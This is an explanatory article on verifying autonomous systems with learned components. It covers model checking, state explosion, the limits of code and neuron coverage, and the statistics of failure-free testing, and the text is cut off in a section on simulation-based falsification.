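# Verifying autonomous systems that learn: the state-space problem and resistance to model checking

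## What model checking is and what makes a learning system different

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system can ever break a stated rule. An engineer writes the rule in a formal notation and builds a model of the system. The model lists the configurations the system can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A program then searches every configuration the model can reach. If none breaks the rule, the rule holds for the model. Otherwise, the program prints a sequence of steps that ends in breaking the rule.

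Model checking is a formal method, a mathematically based technique for specifying and verifying systems. It had its first successes with computer chips and communication protocols, whose designers specify every part. Autonomous cars, aircraft and robots are harder to check because some of their parts learn their behaviour from training data.

### Terms

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal with little or no human intervention. A learning-enabled component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that processes camera images. The two are distinct but often occur together. For example, a warehouse robot may use a trained network to detect people and a short ordinary program to decide when to brake.

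Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system and its requirements serve the actual need in the setting where the system will be used. Suppose a robot is required to stop within half a metre of where it detects a person. Verification establishes whether it does so, and validation establishes whether half a metre is enough when somebody steps out from behind a shelf. Model checking is a verification technique, so it takes the requirement as given.

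Learning-enabled components disrupt the usual way of verifying a safety-critical machine. In civil aviation, a designer starts from requirements for the whole aircraft, derives requirements for each system and then for each item of hardware or software, and justifies every lower requirement by tracing it to a higher one. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), training breaks these links, and the designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the trained algorithm. That algorithm may be a large network with thousands of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), each used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can match a given weight to a given requirement.

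### Frozen, retrained and still learning

The difficulty of the problem depends on when the system learns. Many components learn only during development. Developers train them, fix the weights and install the result, which then behaves as a fixed function of its inputs. The FAA calls this "learned AI". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the process "offline learning" in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Engineers can examine such a component before it enters service, as they would any other software.

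Some developers also collect data from the machines in use, retrain the component and release an update. The component stays fixed between releases, but each release is a different function. The FAA subjects every new version to safety assurance, and the cost of this limits how often a developer can update.

A component that learns in service changes its own weights while it operates, so there is no final version to examine. The FAA concludes that the assurance strategy has to address the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. In 2024, EASA's guidance did not cover applications with online learning, and the agency would not accept them "at this stage".

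In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error from rewards. This can take place entirely in a simulator, after which the developer freezes the result, so reinforcement learning is not always online learning. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent, and took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

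### How a model checker works

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille in France, independently proposed model checking in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for it. In their award lecture, *Model Checking*, they recall that the first reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest.

Model checking needs a model, which is a finite graph. It consists of a set of states S with a start state s₀, a relation R that lists the permitted steps from one state to the next, and a labelling L that records which basic facts are true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so that every path can be continued indefinitely.

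The warehouse robot makes a small example. The robot is in Stop or Go. A person is far, near or in the path. A camera, with a trained network behind it, reports clear or occupied. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states, each of which can be written as a triple such as (Stop, far, clear), the start state. In every step the following happens:

- The person stays in the same zone or moves to a neighbouring one, so nobody gets from far to in the path in a single step.
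- The camera reports occupied if the person's new position is near or in the path, and clear if it is far.
- The robot acts on the camera's previous reading. After clear it goes, and after occupied it stops.

The delay in the last rule stands for the time that a real machine takes to process an image and act on it.

Next comes the property. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time, with operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some time"). The safety requirement for the robot, in words, is "never Go while a person is in the path". In symbols it is

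G ¬(Go ∧ InPath)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The question for the model checker is whether this formula is true of the graph from the start state onward, which logicians write M, s₀ ⊨ f.

The search can proceed forward from the start state, (Stop, far, clear). The reading is clear, so the robot goes, while the person stays far or comes near. The next state is either (Go, far, clear) or (Go, near, occupied). The same two states can follow (Go, far, clear). From (Go, near, occupied), the robot stops and the person may retreat, stay or step into the path, which leads to the start state, (Stop, near, occupied) or (Stop, in path, occupied), respectively. The last two states lead to no new ones. The search has reached five of the 12 states, and none of them has the robot in Go with a person in its path, so the property holds.

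That verdict assumes the camera never misses anyone. If the camera rule allows missed detections, the reading may be either occupied or clear when the person is near or in the path. The same search then reaches ten states, two of which break the property. The shortest counterexample has two steps.

| Step | Robot | Person | Camera | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop | far | clear | The start state |
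| 1 | Go | near | clear | The robot sets off on the earlier clear reading; the person approaches and the camera misses them |
| 2 | Go | in path | occupied | The robot keeps going on the false reading; the camera detects the person one step too late |

A single miss by the camera is enough to cause the violation, and the camera is correct again by the time the violation occurs. An engineer who looked only at the final state would see a correct reading and a moving robot, and might suspect the braking code. The trace shows that the fault occurred one step earlier. Clarke considers it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checking only to find them.

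The founders' own algorithm is easier to see when the search runs backward from the violations. Write "bad" for the two states in which the robot is in Go and a person is in the path. A state can lead to a violation if it is bad itself or if some successor can lead to one:

EF bad = bad ∨ EX(EF bad)

Here E means "along some possible future", X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". The definition refers to itself, but a program can solve it by starting with the empty set and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the set stops changing. For the fallible camera, the set grows from zero states to two, then to five, then to all 12. The start state is among them, so a violation is possible. For the perfect camera, the set stops growing at five states. Two are the bad states, and in the other three the camera reads clear although the person is near or in the path. No permitted step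 enters those three, and the start state is outside the set, so a violation is impossible. The procedure always finishes because the set can only grow and the number of states is finite.

Clarke and Emerson's first algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula and to the square of the number of states. A later version is linear in both. Formulas are usually short, so feasibility depends on the number of states. That number grows exponentially as the engineer adds variables or components, a problem called state explosion.

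### What a property leaves out

A robot that never moves satisfies the safety property, so the engineer must also require that the robot does its work. The engineer can state this requirement in more than one way. The formula GF Go means that the robot moves again and again, forever. It fails even with the perfect camera, because a person may stand in the path forever. The counterexample is a loop in which the robot waits endlessly. The weaker formula AG EF Go, where A means "along all possible futures", requires that from every state the robot can reach, it is still possible for the robot to move again. This formula holds, but only logics that distinguish possible futures from inevitable ones can express it.

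The choice between these formulas is an engineering judgement about what the robot is for. Software can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, but there is no agreed test of whether it is complete. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, doubts that any non-trivial system can be specified completely. A model checker may therefore give a correct verdict on the wrong property, and engineers have to catch that mistake through validation.

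### Testing and theorem proving

A test runs the system, or a simulation of it, and records what happens. It can exercise the real camera in a real warehouse without relying on a model, but a passed test covers only the runs that took place. Suppose the camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each approaching person, independently of the others. A test of 1,000 approaches then has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no misses (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). The model checker finds the fatal sequence however rare it is, because it examines every step the model permits. For the same reason, its verdict does not show how often the sequence would occur. Engineers who need that number must add probabilities to the model.

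Theorem proving establishes a property by logical deduction. It can handle infinitely many states because it doesn't enumerate them, but someone has to find the argument. For the robot, the natural proof is by induction, which requires showing that the property is true at the start and that every step from a state where it is true leads to another such state. The second part fails because the property is true in (Go, near, clear), but one step later the robot may be moving with a person in its path. The perfect camera never produces that state, but the property alone does not exclude it. To complete the proof, someone has to think of adding the fact that the camera reads clear only when the person is far.

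This takes a minute for 12 states, but Emerson recalls that manual proofs for real programs in the 1970s were tedious and took ingenuity. The proof for a very short program could fill a paper of several pages. Proof methods also gave little help with programs that contained errors, as most do. Clarke and colleagues list this as one reason model checking spread faster. Computer tools now do much of the work in theorem proving, but finding the missing fact can still require a specialist.

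### Where the learned part enters the model

The robot's braking rule is the same in both versions of the example. The verdict changed because of one line about the camera, the learning-enabled component. Engineers can generate an exact model of a computer chip from its design, and Sifakis attributes the early success of model checking in hardware to this. They can't read the camera rule off the camera's network in the same way, even though every weight is on file, because the weights are numbers applied to pixels and contain no statement about people, near or far.

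The missed detection in the model is also less random than it looks, since a frozen network typically gives the same answer to the same image. The model allows two readings for a nearby person because it records only the person's zone, not the image, and some images of nearby people yield "occupied" while others yield "clear". Allowing both readings is cautious but pessimistic, because it lets the camera miss the same person for any number of steps in a row. To get a more favourable verdict, an engineer would have to use evidence about the network to justify a rule that excludes every miss of a person who is near or in the path. Banning two misses in a row would not help, because one miss is enough for a violation.

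Retraining puts that evidence in doubt. A new version may detect and miss different people than the old one did, so a rule that held for one release may not hold for the next. If a component learns in service, the rule can change during the behaviour the engineer is trying to check. The engineer could include the weights in the state, but a single 32-bit weight would increase the number of states from 12 to about 52 billion.

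### The two disputes

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Most people who build, regulate and study these machines could accept that requirement, but they disagree about what evidence would satisfy it. Some would focus on better tests and simulations of the whole machine. Others would model-check its decisions on the assumption that perception can fail, or prove properties of the trained network directly. Still others would leave the learned parts largely unproven and check a simple monitor that can stop the machine.

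The other dispute is about why engineers so seldom use exhaustive checking, even on software with no learned components. In the award lecture, Emerson said that large organisations, from hardware vendors to government agencies, depended on model checking. Clarke noted in the same lecture that it was less common for software than for hardware, and gave the technical reason that state explosion is particularly serious for software. Other proposed explanations are that engineers lack training, that certification rules and contracts do not reward a proof, or that only specialists can operate the tools. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from conventional software and from formal methods in general, so applying it to model checking alone, or to machines that learn, requires further inference.

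## Why learned behaviour cannot be covered by conventional tests

The warehouse robot had 12 states, few enough to check by hand. Real machines have far more, which makes both testing and model checking harder. A tester who cannot try every situation has to pick a sample and argue that it represents the rest. In conventional software, the program's branches support that argument by dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program handles the same way. A trained network has no such branches, so it is much harder to argue that results from tested inputs will hold for untested ones.

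### How the number of states grows

Each yes/no variable in a model doubles the number of configurations, so n variables give 2ⁿ. Even at a million tests a second, which would be extraordinary for a physical machine, testing every configuration soon becomes impractical as n grows.

| Yes/no variables | Configurations | Time to try each once, at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | A thousandth of a second |
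| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The state counts of components multiply in the same way, so k components with m states each give mᵏ combined states. With ten people, each in one of three zones and with one of two camera readings, the warehouse model has 2 × 6¹⁰ states, or about 121 million. With 20 people it has about 7 × 10¹⁵. These figures are upper limits, because a machine may never enter some of the configurations. The robot with the perfect camera, for example, reached only five of its 12.

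In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) uses computer memory to show how large the number of states can grow. Ten one-bit memory cells have 1,024 states, which a modern model checker can handle easily. The 64-kilobyte cache that serves one core of an Intel Core i7 processor has about 2^512,000 states, a number with more than 154,000 digits. Tripakis ranks state explosion as the number one problem in formal verification.

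Physical quantities such as speed and distance can take any value within a range, so the number of combinations depends on how finely the engineer divides them. If she describes a car's situation with six quantities and divides each into 100 steps, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² combinations. Making the steps ten times finer multiplies that total by a million. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber et al., 2012) describes model checking as applying to systems that are finite-state or have a finite-state abstraction. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in speed or distance the model may ignore.

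A camera adds one input for every pixel. Even a tiny greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10^1,888. Nearly all of these pictures are noise that no camera will record. The ones that matter, with people, forklifts and shadows in them, are a minute fraction of the total. But nobody has a formula that picks them out, so a tester can collect examples but cannot list them all.

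The order of events also multiplies the cases to test. Ten actions that can happen in any order allow 10! = 3,628,800 sequences. A camera that gives one of two readings ten times a second can produce 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, different series of readings in a minute. This growth is a bigger problem for testing than for model checking, because a test follows one series from beginning to end, whereas a model checker explores states, and many series pass through the same state. The robot's 12 states cover every series of readings, however long. The ten actions produce only 1,024 configurations if each is recorded only as done or not yet done.

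Faults that depend on the order of events can survive a good deal of testing even in software with no learned parts. In 2001, Chan, Anderson and colleagues reported in *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts* on a research model of the Boeing 777's electrical power system. Simulation had made them fairly confident that the model was correct. The model checker then found a sequence in which a circuit breaker failure left one generator supplying both main power circuits. The breaker's recovery triggered no change elsewhere in the model, so the single generator went on supplying both circuits although no component was still faulty. To catch this in simulation, the engineers would have needed tests in which parts fail and then recover.

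Other road users, pilots or warehouse staff enlarge the state space in several ways at once. A pedestrian has a position and a speed, may act before or after the machine does, and reacts to it. A tester who scripts the pedestrian's path in advance leaves out that reaction.

### Situations a tester cannot set up

A human makes many of the decisions for a remotely piloted aircraft, and testers can send the onboard software any command the pilot might send. In an autonomous aircraft, the software makes those decisions. It estimates what surrounds the aircraft, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, which changes what the sensors record next. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Testers can set the starting point and some of the surroundings, but the later inputs depend on what the aircraft does.

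To test how such a machine behaves in a particular situation, the tester has to find a starting state and a sequence of events that lead to it. The warehouse robot broke its safety rule after its camera missed a person just as that person came near. The model checker treated this miss as one permitted step among others, but a tester in a real warehouse cannot directly make the camera miss someone at a chosen moment. She would have to find a combination of clothing, light and posture that makes this particular network miss a person, and present it at the right time. She could also disconnect the camera and feed in a false "clear" signal, but that would test the braking rule without showing whether the network ever makes that mistake.

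Recordings have a similar limit, because a recorded drive contains only what the cameras picked up along the route the car took. If new software brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches the car's position. A simulator can generate the new view, but doing so faithfully is laborious. According to *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing tools, it is fairly easy to define a scenario such as a truck approaching from the left while a pedestrian starts to cross, but hard to turn it into continuous video and radar data that agree with each other.

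### What autonomy adds and what learning adds

A machine can be autonomous without having learned anything. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a 2024 paper for a committee of the engineering association IEEE, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues treat artificial intelligence as "somewhat orthogonal" to their subject. They characterise autonomy by independent decisions, limited human intervention, and operation in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even intelligently, but they call it automated rather than autonomous because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict its decisions.

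Autonomy on its own creates three difficulties for a tester, even when programmers have written every line by hand:

- The designers cannot model conditions that they have not thought of, and a machine that works in the open will meet some of them.
- A planner on board composes the machine's actions as it goes, so there is no fixed list of behaviours to try.
- The machine usually keeps its own simplified picture of its surroundings and acts on that. Leahy and colleagues see no clear way to verify that the picture is right.

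Learning brings other difficulties, which also arise in systems without autonomy, such as a network that sorts X-ray images for a radiologist. One is that nobody writes down the function the network computes. The developer supplies examples and training finds a function that fits them, which is why the FAA finds no chain of requirements leading down to the weights. Foretellix quotes a remark that neural networks have a record of past performance but no specification.

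A system may also learn a function that fits the examples but differs from the one the developer had in mind. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives the example of a program that moves through a grid of cells. Its programmer may believe that it has learned to reach the goal, when it has learned to reach a green cell and the goal happened to be green. No test in that grid can distinguish the two behaviours. The paper also warns against relying on a network's accuracy on test data, because that accuracy carries over to service only if future data resemble the data already collected.

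A trained network can also give a different answer after a very small change to its input, whether from sensor noise or an attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), traced this partly to the large number of values in each input. In a simplified example, a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01. Every pixel is then changed by 0.01, which is too little for most people to notice. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, every pixel adds 0.0001 and the score rises by 1. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A tester who adds random noise to images could therefore run thousands of tests and conclude that the network is stable, even though a harmful change of the same size exists for each image.

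Conventional programs also change their behaviour abruptly, for instance when a speed passes a limit. But that limit is written in the code, so a tester can place one test just below it and one just above. In a network, no line of code marks the boundary between "clear" and "occupied", which runs through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

Finally, the behaviour changes with each retraining. A programmer who fixes a fault in conventional code can often show that the fix affects only certain functions and repeat the tests for those, but retraining may alter every weight. If developers add the failed case to the training data, the new network may handle that case and still fail on similar ones. According to Foretellix, nobody can be sure that retraining has fixed "the full bug" without a lot of testing. The developers also have to check that the network has not started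 failing on cases it used to handle.

The difficulties of verifying autonomy and learning compound each other in a machine that both makes its own decisions and perceives with a trained network. Its decisions may take it into situations that were absent from the training data, where it must still act. If the network only recognises objects and ordinary code makes the decisions, as in the warehouse robot, engineers can test the decision-making code or prove it correct in the usual ways and focus their concerns on the recognition. They cannot do this when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate decision-making part.

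### Why code coverage says little about a network

Test engineers use code coverage as a standard measure of whether they have tested a program enough. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute at least once, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes that they trigger at its decision points. Neither proves a program correct, but low coverage shows that there is code the tests have not run, and an engineer can ask which requirement that code serves.

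The robot's braking rule fits this scheme well. It has one decision with two outcomes, go and stop. Two tests achieve full branch coverage, and each checks a written requirement.

By contrast, the code that runs the camera's network repeats one short calculation for every artificial neuron, the small unit from which developers build a network. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, and in many designs replaces a negative sum with zero. Every image goes through the same instructions in the same order. The only decision is whether a sum is negative, and a single image will normally make some sums negative and others positive. One picture of an empty floor can therefore bring both statement and branch coverage close to 100 per cent, although the tester has not yet shown the network a person.

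Coverage tools measure how much of the code the tests run, but a learned system's important choices depend on its weights, which are data. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would make the robot useless but hardly change the coverage report.

### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute. Instead of lines of code, they counted neurons. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input drives its output above a chosen threshold t, and neuron coverage is the covered share of all neurons:

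neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

When Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their networks, code coverage always reached 100 per cent, while neuron coverage, their new measure, never exceeded 34 per cent. They also built a search that altered images to raise neuron coverage and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The search found thousands of wrong outputs, including steering errors by networks trained for driving.

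That result does not show whether the search succeeded because it pursued coverage or because it pursued disagreement. Li, Ma and colleagues examined this question in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In their preliminary experiments, inputs built to fool a network were spread throughout the regions that such coverage measures define. They concluded that earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for errors and owed little to high coverage.

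Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing attack methods to reward the activation of more neurons, and compared the resulting sets of tests. Sets with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. If neuron coverage worked as code coverage should, the sets with higher coverage would have found more defects.

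*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison using a larger network and sharper images. It confirmed that searches guided by coverage exposed fewer defects than searches guided by gradients, which follow the direction where a small change to the input alters the output most. But retraining on the inputs from the gradient search did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found. Coverage-guided tests may therefore find different kinds of failure, even though the coverage percentage is a poor guide to when testing can stop.

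One possible reason for the weak results is that the definition considers each neuron separately, whereas a network's answer depends on which neurons are active together. In principle, two images could cover every neuron, each activating a different half, and leave nearly every combination untested.

### "Near-infinite state systems"

The US Air Force described the testing problem before deep networks became the standard way to process camera images. Its *Report on Technology Horizons*, delivered in May 2010 by chief scientist Werner Dahm, set out research priorities for the following two decades. Dahm expected autonomous systems to bring large gains in capability and savings in personnel, but he thought the greatest technical barrier was the lack of any way to verify and validate what he called "near-infinite state systems".

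Dahm argued that a highly adaptable system can face so many input states that testers can directly try only an insignificant fraction of them. He concluded that engineers could not verify such systems by the methods of the day, or therefore certify them for anything but comparatively trivial uses. An adversary who did not insist on certification could field them anyway and gain an advantage. In his covering letter, Dahm estimated that a solution might take a decade or more. *Chief scientist describes future technology*, a Wright-Patterson Air Force Base news item on one of his talks, describes the standard he had in mind as proof that the systems would perform as they should in every imaginable scenario.

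The U.S. Air Force report also set researchers the challenge of building, by 2017, decision-making systems for functions such as battle management and logistics, along with verification methods to assess how much confidence the systems deserved across their state space. Measuring confidence is a more modest goal than the news item's standard of good performance in every imaginable scenario.

Four years later, the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, a group of researchers and engineers, held its first meeting at the US Naval Research Laboratory on 16 and 17 April 2014. The organisers wanted to know whether a mathematical space could ease some of their state-space problems. The group's report does not define "mathematical space". One plausible reading is a way of arranging situations so that those the machine handles alike lie close together, which could let one test represent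 many nearby situations. Branches in conventional code group inputs in a similar way.

The participants produced a list of open research challenges instead of such a space. They found that existing tools handled uncertainty, complexity and unstructured surroundings badly. One of their examples was a robot sent to a shop for a gallon of milk. The order mentions only the milk. The robot may also have to cross a street, depending on the route, and it must avoid running people over at all times, which the person giving the order will not think to mention. A tester who works only from the stated task would miss most of what can go wrong.

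The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group also agreed that autonomous systems have no corner cases in the usual sense, because the whole system is "effectively one massive corner case". A corner case is a rare combination of conditions at the edge of what a system normally meets, and the term assumes a well-understood middle from which testers can generalise. The remark suggests that the participants felt they had little of that middle, but it overstates their position. They also asked how to construct tests that find the boundary cases in the larger state space, which makes sense only if the space has some boundaries. Another of their questions was how to reproduce in the physical world the boundary cases found in simulation, which is the difficulty of the closed loop again.

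The participants called deciding how much evidence is enough the core problem. A few runs cannot verify a system unless someone proves that they represent the full range of situations, and the participants had no rule for how many samples would be enough without such a proof. They doubted that existing regulators had one either, and described the foundations of current certification thresholds as "murky at best".

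### Why a large count does not settle the matter

Dahm argues that learning systems have so many states that testing them all is impossible, and concludes that the systems cannot be verified. The inference about testing is sound, but the conclusion about verification does not follow from the number of states alone, because a verification method need not check them one at a time.

A set too large for any computer to list can still have a short description if its structure is regular. For example, 100 yes/no variables have 2⁹⁹ configurations, about 6 × 10²⁹, in which an even number of variables are "yes". To check whether a configuration belongs to this set, one can go through the variables in order, remembering only whether the number of "yes" values so far is odd or even. A diagram of this procedure needs 199 decision points.

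Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, used diagrams of this kind to check models with more than 10²⁰ states, when published methods that listed states individually reached about 10⁸. They observed that a system built from many components often has a regular structure, which makes its state space much simpler than its size suggests. They also made clear that the diagrams do not always prevent state explosion, because a diagram can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables if the structure is irregular.

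Chan and colleagues showed that the count can be a poor guide. They compared their Boeing power model with a model of part of the requirements for TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of impending collisions.

| | TCAS II model | Boeing 777 power model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no variables | 227 | 101 |
| States | About 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ | About 10²⁷ |
| States the model can reach | At least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ | At least 10¹⁵ |
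| First attempts at checking | Many properties checked | No non-trivial analysis feasible |

The smaller model was harder to check, and Chan and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the parts of each model took turns. In the collision-avoidance model, each part signalled when it had finished its turn, whatever it had done. In the power model, a part signalled only if its own state had changed, so the sequence of signals depended on everything that had happened before, and the checker had to track many more ways to complete a step. One of their remedies was a counter that controlled the turns. It added variables and reachable states, but the checks became substantially faster and needed less memory.

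None of these models contained a learned component. People wrote them, and people tend to write in modules, with repeated parts and limited connections between them. Training is not designed to produce this structure. The operations in a network's code are highly regular, but no engineer planned its weights, and the set of images in which the network misses a person may have no short description. A modern model checker could probably handle the warehouse with ten people and 121 million states easily, but someone would still have to supply the rule for the camera.

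## The case for better testing and simulation

A tester can find out how the warehouse robot's camera behaves without writing a rule for it, by putting the real camera, network and brakes on a real floor, having people walk past and recording what happens. Advocates of testing accept that no test campaign will reach every state, so they propose to sample the situations the robot will meet in service, estimate how often it fails in them, and search separately for conditions that make it fail.

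Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023), in *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, claim that nobody can verify the function of an AI system analytically, so developers use data-driven methods such as scenario-based testing. That overstates the case, because researchers have proved some properties of some trained networks. But a physical test does have an advantage over any proof about a model, because it exercises the hardware and software that will go into service, along with any faults that nobody thought to model.

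### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance. The same rule works for time or distance, so t hours without a failure give a bound of 3/t per hour. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces 3.

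The number of states does not appear in the formula. The bound depends only on how many trials the tester ran and how she chose them, whether the camera can receive 12 different pictures or 10^1,888. This is the testers' best answer to the state-space problem. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on whether the country has five million voters or fifty million.

The rule gives a practical test when the target is modest. To show that the camera misses at most one approaching person in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 approaches without a miss. At one a minute, that takes 500 hours, or three weeks of round-the-clock testing. If the camera misses one person, she needs about 47,000 approaches in total to support the same claim.

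Safety engineers often quote a much stricter target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour for life-critical systems. The rule then requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would still need 340 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing to establish the reliability levels that life-critical conventional software needs. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as developers find and repair faults, did not remove the need for this testing.

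Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which combines several separately written versions of a program. This design reduces the testing needed only if the versions fail independently. In that case, two versions that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. Testing one version to the 30,000-hour level takes some 90,000 hours, which a hundred units can complete in under six weeks. But programmers may make the same mistake in the same difficult part of the program, and ruling out joint failures by testing alone would mean running the pair for the original three billion hours.

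Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. A NASA page on formal methods concludes that developers of life-critical systems therefore have no choice but to use formal methods. The arithmetic supports the premise, but the conclusion needs further argument because a proof about a model does not give a failure rate for the machine either.

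Many useful targets are well above 10⁻⁹. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He expects standards to omit such measurement because it is not always practical, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

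### Three assumptions behind the number

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions represent service and the system does not change.

Test trials can easily be less independent than they seem. Showing a frozen network the same picture 30,000 times amounts to a single trial. Thirty thousand approaches by the same five volunteers under the same lamps provide more evidence than that, but far less than 30,000 independent approaches would.

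Test conditions are representative if each kind of situation occurs about as often in the test as it will in service. Suppose 1 per cent of real approaches happen at dusk with the lights off, and the camera misses one person in ten in those conditions. Its overall miss rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the target. A tester who worked only in daylight could complete all 30,000 approaches without discovering this. She couldn't detect the problem from the resulting figure either, because the formula uses only the number of trials.

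The final assumption is that the system tested is the one that goes into service, so strictly speaking, retraining resets the count of failure-free trials to zero.

### Evidence from the road

Fortune (2016), citing US Department of Transportation figures, reports that 32,028 people died on American roads in 2013 while drivers covered about 3 trillion miles, or one death per 94 million miles. By the 3/n rule, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average human driver. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 13 years to drive that far.

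Showing that the fleet is better takes far longer, because the tester has to distinguish two similar rates. Suppose the fleet causes 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Over a distance in which humans would cause 68 deaths, it would cause about 54. Chance alone moves a count of 68 up or down by about eight, so 54 is only just low enough to show a difference at the 95 per cent level. The fleet would have to drive more than 6 billion miles to cover that distance.

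In *Driving to Safety*, a well-known 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used calculations of this kind to estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even under aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune, Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. Driving 10 million miles without a death would not rule out a death rate 28 times that of human drivers.

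Fleets have since passed that distance. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of January 2025. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, compared crash rates over those miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places. The robotaxis had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, of crashes that set off an airbag and of crashes with a suspected serious injury.

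The distance of 56.7 million miles is large enough to support a conclusion about injuries, but not about deaths. At the national rates for 2013, human drivers would have injured about 43 people over that distance and caused only 0.6 deaths, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would more likely than not have caused none. The comparison also covers only the cities and roads where the cars were driving, and a series of software versions rather than the next one. A company can collect such evidence only after it has put the cars on the road, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what it could show beforehand.

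### Choosing scenarios and searching for failures

Most miles on the road are uneventful, but a tester using a simulator can go straight to the difficult moments without putting anyone at risk. She starts with an abstract scenario, such as "a car cuts in from the left", and lists what can vary, including the speed, the gap and the weather. Software then picks values and runs each concrete version. *RoboVAST* (2026) presents a framework that does this for robots, spreading the runs over many computers. Developers can use it to plan how many runs to make, monitor which test objectives they have met, and get a verdict and performance measurements.

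If the software picks the values at random, most runs will still pass comfortably. Falsification uses each run to choose the next one. It replaces the verdict of pass or fail with a measure of how close the run came to violating the property, which specialists call robustness. Suppose the warehouse robot has to stay more than half a metre from everyone while it moves. The robustness of a run is then

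smallest gap during the run − 0.5 metres

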